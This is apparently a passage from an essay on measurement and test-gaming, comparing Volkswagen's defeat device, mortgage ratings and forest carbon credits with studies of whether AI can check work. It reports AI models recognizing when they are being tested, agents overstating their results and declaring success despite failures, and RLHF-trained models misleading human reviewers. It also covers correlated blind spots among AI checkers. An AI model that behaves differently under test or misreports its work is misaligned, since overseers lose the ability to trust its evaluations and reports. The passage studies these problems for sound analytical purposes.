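Hidden tests are less useful if a system behaves differently when it detects a test. Engineers wrote Volkswagen's software to do this. Evaluators have reported that some AI models recognize test situations without being programmed to, which makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

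### Where a better measurement was available

One independent measurement was enough to uncover Volkswagen's fraud because the outcome already existed and somebody could measure it. The West Virginia team measured what regulators cared about, the grams of NOx that the cars emitted on the road. The team also knew what the same cars emitted in the laboratory, so it did not have to estimate a counterfactual. Volkswagen did not confess immediately, but it had to explain the discrepancy to regulators.

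In 2006, nobody could measure how a mortgage security would perform in a future housing slump. A skeptic could have questioned the model's assumptions, as in the example of the 100 mortgages, and calculated the loss if many borrowers defaulted together. That would have been a useful warning, but a rating agency could have answered that such a slump was very unlikely. Investors then suffered the losses that the ratings were supposed to help them avoid, and those losses settled the argument.

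Waiting doesn't settle the argument about forests either, because satellites will never show what would have happened to a protected forest without the project. More studies can narrow the range of estimates. The existing ones make it very likely that the projects as a group claimed several times too much, but they give much weaker evidence about any single project. Buyers reacted despite the uncertainty. Swinfield and colleagues report that the controversy helped reduce the value of the voluntary carbon market by more than $1.1 billion in 2023.

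The checker's independence mattered as well as the quality of the measurement. The West Virginia team gained nothing if a car passed. A second rating agency could lose business by being strict. Forest developers and certifiers both earned more when there were more credits, a conflict of interest that Verra's new rules reduce.

### Gaming that nobody found

The known cases of gaming are a biased sample, because people are most likely to detect gaming where a better measurement exists. Suppose 100 companies each game a test, and somebody could measure the outcome directly in 50 of those cases. If 25 of those 50 cases come to light but only two of the other 50 do, a reader of the record would conclude that gaming usually ends when somebody takes a better measurement, although 73 of the companies would still be gaming their tests undetected.

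Volkswagen's cheating might not have been discovered if the ICCT had not wanted a good example to show European lawmakers. Other manufacturers may have cheated too. In a later review of European diesel cars built before the road test began in 2017, the ICCT found "suspicious" NOx levels in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages, which it took as a sign that the cars probably had illegal defeat devices. However, high emissions don't prove cheating. IIASA (2017) lists engine settings, broken equipment, poor maintenance and tampering by owners among the other possible reasons diesel vehicles emit more on the road than in the laboratory.

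The record is also biased in the other direction, toward failures, because tests that work don't produce scandals. A collection of scandals therefore can't show how often tests fail. To estimate that, researchers have to choose cases without knowing in advance whether anything went wrong, as in a random audit.

The forest reviews come closest. Swinfield and colleagues covered 44 projects, 45% of those that had produced credits by 2020, and chose them by whether data were available. They could calculate the uncertainty for 42 projects, of which 32 had claimed significantly more than the evidence supported. Three of the 44 had claimed less than they achieved.

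## Whether AI can supply checks as fast as it supplies actions

People did most of the checking in these cases, and their time was limited. Catalini and colleagues' forecast of a growing measurability gap depends on that limit. But AI can also check work, and if it checks work as well as it produces it, the gap they predict may never appear.

Checking an action involves judging the proposal, writing the checks it must pass, reviewing the finished work and finding out what happened as a result. AI already helps with all four, but it is much better at some than at others.

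### Judging proposals

Cunningham suggests that language models may be better at refereeing papers than at writing them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a similar skill on proposals for AI safety research. An AI model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

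The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and chance could explain the results of all the others. The researchers themselves were right an estimated 77% of the time. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* and found two newer models near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra below it. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. It does show that the models have not learned to predict these judgments the way they have learned to write proofs and code.

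The human figure of 77% also needs care, because it describes pairs of proposals that the test's designers had selected for being clear. To estimate it, Baig and colleagues took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher who had not discussed it with the first researcher, then checked whether the same proposal came out ahead. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, so on an ordinary pair, one expert's opinion barely predicted another's. That weakens Leike's hope that people could supervise AI research by judging its proposals without waiting for the results.

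Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting.

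A reader of the *TASTE* post doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. More time might raise agreement, but the answer scored as correct would still be another researcher's opinion. Nobody carried out the 135 projects, so a model could get a perfect score by sharing the researchers' mistakes.

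AI does much better when it can try an idea and see the result. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning its experiments needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce well-defined failures, such as deception, in small models, and that their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A benchmark scored each method after about 30 minutes of training.

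The social sciences show a similar division. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers 2026), the newest models produced better study designs in political economy than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but they mostly failed to pick better questions. An earlier test, *TastyBench*, found models quite bad at predicting how quickly papers would gain citations, though its designers suspect that citations are a poor proxy for good research. A city could reasonably ask AI to design the lottery for its training course and choose which records to keep, but it has much less reason to trust AI to predict which of several plausible courses will raise earnings.

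### Writing new checks

A measurer who discovers that optimizers are exploiting the existing checks needs new ones. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models are much better at judging whether an answer meets a standard than at listing everything that does.

In their simplest test, a model saw a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either judged one word at a time or listed all the words that followed the rule. The researchers scored both tasks using F1. For the listing task, F1 is twice the number of correct words the model lists, divided by the sum of the number of words it lists and the number that follow the rule. If six words follow the rule and a model lists four words, three of them correct, it scores 2 × 3 ÷ (4 + 6) = 0.6.

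In one family of models, the score for judging rose from 0.60 for the smallest model (3 billion parameters) to 0.77 for the largest (72 billion), and the score for listing rose from 0.26 to 0.48. The gap between the two scores hardly narrowed. When the researchers asked the models for a short program that applied the rule, the programs scored about 0.99, so the models had interpreted the rule correctly.

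Ordinary programming tasks rarely come with such a simple rule. A model has to read a description and some examples, then write tests that accept correct programs and reject wrong ones. Models that judged individual programs well, with scores from 0.74 to 0.90, wrote sets of tests that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. The tests required things that weren't in the description. For example, a test for a function that sorts a list might also require a particular error message for an empty list.

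Omissions are especially hard to find because they leave a reviewer with no item to challenge. When Chen and colleagues planted wrong items and omissions in answer keys, models detected the wrong items six to seven times as often as the omissions. In a collection of 43,227 scored items from real use, omissions outnumbered wrongly included answers by ten to one.

An incomplete list of acceptable answers leads a checker to reject good work, which wastes effort. An incomplete list of harms is usually worse because it leads a checker to accept bad work. If a city asks AI for everything that could go wrong with a training course and the list omits the loss of teachers from local schools, the course can pass every check while the schools get worse. Chen and colleagues did not test lists of harms, but the same weakness seems likely because these lists, like the ones they tested, have to be complete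 without a simple rule to generate them.

The main results come from models, many of them small, that answered without time to reason. Reasoning almost eliminated the gap for GPT-5.1 where a simple rule existed. It helped less reliably with writing tests of programs, where it cut one Claude Opus model's gap from 0.27 to 0.10 but did not help GPT-5.1.

Checking the tests against a known correct program helped more. The researchers discarded any set of tests that rejected such a program. The remaining sets rejected at most 5% of correct programs, down from between 58% and 92%, but only 5% to 39% of the sets remained. In many of the discarded sets, the models had chosen good inputs but miscalculated the correct outputs. The researchers rescued these sets by replacing each wrong expected output with the correct program's output. This produced 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable sets, which still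 caught about 94% of wrong programs.

A city could similarly test new checks on its past courses. A check that fails a course known to have raised ten-year earnings is probably flawed. But a programmer can write a correct reference program in an afternoon, while a city has to wait ten years to learn whether a course raised those earnings.

New checks can keep pace with an optimizer when they can be applied immediately. When Motwani and colleagues kept adding criteria for short stories, the newest criterion always carried half the weight. The older ones shared the other half equally, so with ten criteria, each older one counted for about 6%. The model quickly learned to meet the new criterion but could not ignore the rest. The method also improved answers to health questions, by 14.6% over the untrained model on a standard benchmark.

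### Reviewing twice as much work

AI is already giving software firms more work to review. Programmers submit most changes as pull requests, which colleagues usually review before adding them to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. New hires do not explain the increase, because the 246 developers active in both periods also more than doubled their output. The share of changes that the firm later undid did not rise.

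The constant share of reverted changes is encouraging, because widespread careless work would probably have forced the firm to undo a larger share of its changes. But because the number of changes doubled, the number of failures doubled too. If 2% of changes were reverted, for example, the average developer would have gone from 0.42 reverted changes a month to 0.89.

A revert rate also misses many problems. Programmers often repair a fault with another change instead of undoing the first. A security flaw may stay hidden for years, and code that works today may be hard to modify later. The rate can even fall when checking gets worse, because hurried reviewers notice fewer faults and so undo fewer changes.

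Between July 2025 and April 2026, the firm's average spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests rose to about 1.7 times their earlier number. Its spending on the tool per pull request therefore rose about twelvefold, not counting the time people spent on reviews.

Older figures from other firms show more strain on review. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring developers' work. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, the average pull request was 154% larger, and review time rose by 91%. The number of bugs rose by only 9%, perhaps because the code was better or because people had not yet found all the bugs.

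AI can also help with the reviews. In the survey of developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used AI to understand pull requests, and only 1% had no experience of AI review. But 89% checked whether AI's comments were valid, which takes time too. Suppose a review takes 30 minutes. AI cuts the reading to 10 minutes but makes five comments that each take 3 minutes to check, so the review now takes 25 minutes. If the number of pull requests doubles, the reviewer spends 50 minutes instead of 30. The survey's results likewise do not support the idea that AI review removes the problem of volume.

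Reviewers also can't rely on an AI system's own account of its work. Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Someone who read only the models' reports would have thought they had come closer, but Epoch could tell that the reports overstated the results because it had a measured human result to compare them with.

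Trehan and Chopra (2026) found similar behavior in four attempts to have AI agents produce a machine learning paper from start to finish. Three attempts failed, and the agents repeatedly declared success despite obvious failures. Newer models still need careful review. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

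Training a model on people's approval can make their reviews of its answers less reliable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Training on human feedback made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems. Those models are old, but the RLHS shopping experiment found much the same in 2025. More time would help reviewers resist convincing wrong answers, but they will have less time for each answer if output doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same.

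### Whether AI checkers miss the same errors

If people have too little time to check an AI system's work, a firm can have another AI system review it. Catalini and colleagues call this a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence, because the systems may have "correlated blind spots". Iyengar's eight AI judges, for example, often accepted the same wrong answers to mathematics problems.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using a wider sample of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, and so did larger, more accurate models, even when different companies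 had built them.

Part of the similarity may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. A more controlled experiment gave models a known flaw and tested whether checkers built from them could detect it. Mint Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports that Fornasiere and colleagues used one model fixated on Italian food and another fixated on military submarines. From each they built an activation oracle, a checker that reads a model's internal activity and answers questions about it. Each oracle tended to miss its source model's fixation but caught the other model's. The pattern also appeared in 20 models that the researchers had trained to keep a secret word.

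That result supports the usual reply to the objection, which is to use a different model as the checker. The benefit is easy to calculate. If two checkers each miss a share p of faults, and the correlation between their misses is r, then

Share that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, 4% of faults get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, 12% do, and with a correlation of 1 the second checker adds nothing. If the second checker instead misses 40% of faults but does so independently of the first, 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% get past both. A firm may therefore do better with a weaker checker of a different kind than with a second copy of its best one.

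The strongest models tend to make similar mistakes, so using different tools and data may catch more errors than using different brands of model. Running a program helps because its output doesn't depend on any model's predictions. Chen and colleagues, for example, ran a correct program to get the answers to tests that models had written. Debate between AI systems also needs variety, because the judge won't hear about a flaw that neither debater can detect.

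Fresh data can also correct a mistake that several models learned from the same old documents. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models could recognize a fact as true before they could supply it, so checking was at first easier for them than producing. The researchers then trained the models on a different cure for the same disease. The models gave the new cure when asked for it, but often accepted both the old and the new when asked to check an answer.

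An AI system that checks plans for a city could confuse the old and new versions of a rule whenever the city changes one. It might approve one course that admits people under last year's rules and another that follows this year's. Giving the checker the current rulebook would probably help, but asking three more models might not if all of them had learned both versions.

### Waiting for the world

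AI can make measuring much cheaper. It can read satellite images, sort interview answers, match records across agencies and search complaints for early signs of harm. This should help most with diffuse effects. By the earlier calculation, detecting a $300 effect on yearly earnings takes about 320,000 people. If following each person costs $50, the study costs $16 million, not counting the policy itself. If AI lowers the cost to $5 a person, the study costs $1.6 million, and a government could afford many more. Each study would still need a comparison group that the policy had not affected.

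Cheaper analysis does much less to shorten the wait for results. Suppose a city takes 3 months to set up the lottery for its course, waits 10 years, then spends 9 months collecting records and 6 months analyzing them. The whole evaluation takes 11.5 years. If AI does everything except the waiting ten times faster, the evaluation takes 10.15 years, only 12% less. If a software experiment takes 1 hour to run and 99 hours to prepare and analyze, the same speedup cuts the total from 100 hours to 10.9. AI will therefore speed up learning most in fields where results already arrive quickly.

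It could also speed up the response once harm appears, though that helps little where the harm takes years to show.

AI can shorten the wait itself only by predicting the outcome, either from early signs such as two-year employment or from the plan alone. Even imperfect predictions would help. Suppose 20 of 100 proposed courses would raise earnings, and an AI system correctly classifies 80% of the good courses and 80% of the bad ones. It would recommend 16 good courses and 16 bad ones. A city that followed its advice would succeed half the time, compared with a fifth of the time if it chose at random.

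But the city would need to know that the system was right 80% of the time. It could test the system on courses from 2016, whose ten-year results are now available, but those results may have been in the system's training data. Epoch's research test had this problem with two newer models, which did better than the others but had already been exposed to the human method they were supposed to match. The city could remove the old results from the training data, but that would be expensive and hard to do completely. Even then, the changing job market would remain a problem.

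Forecasts about the next year are easier to test, and an AI system could make thousands of them and learn from its mistakes. Its record would be useful evidence of general forecasting skill, but weaker evidence that it can predict ten-year effects. For example, a course can help people find their first job without teaching them anything that employers will still want in 2036, and a system with an excellent record on one-year forecasts might consistently miss this.
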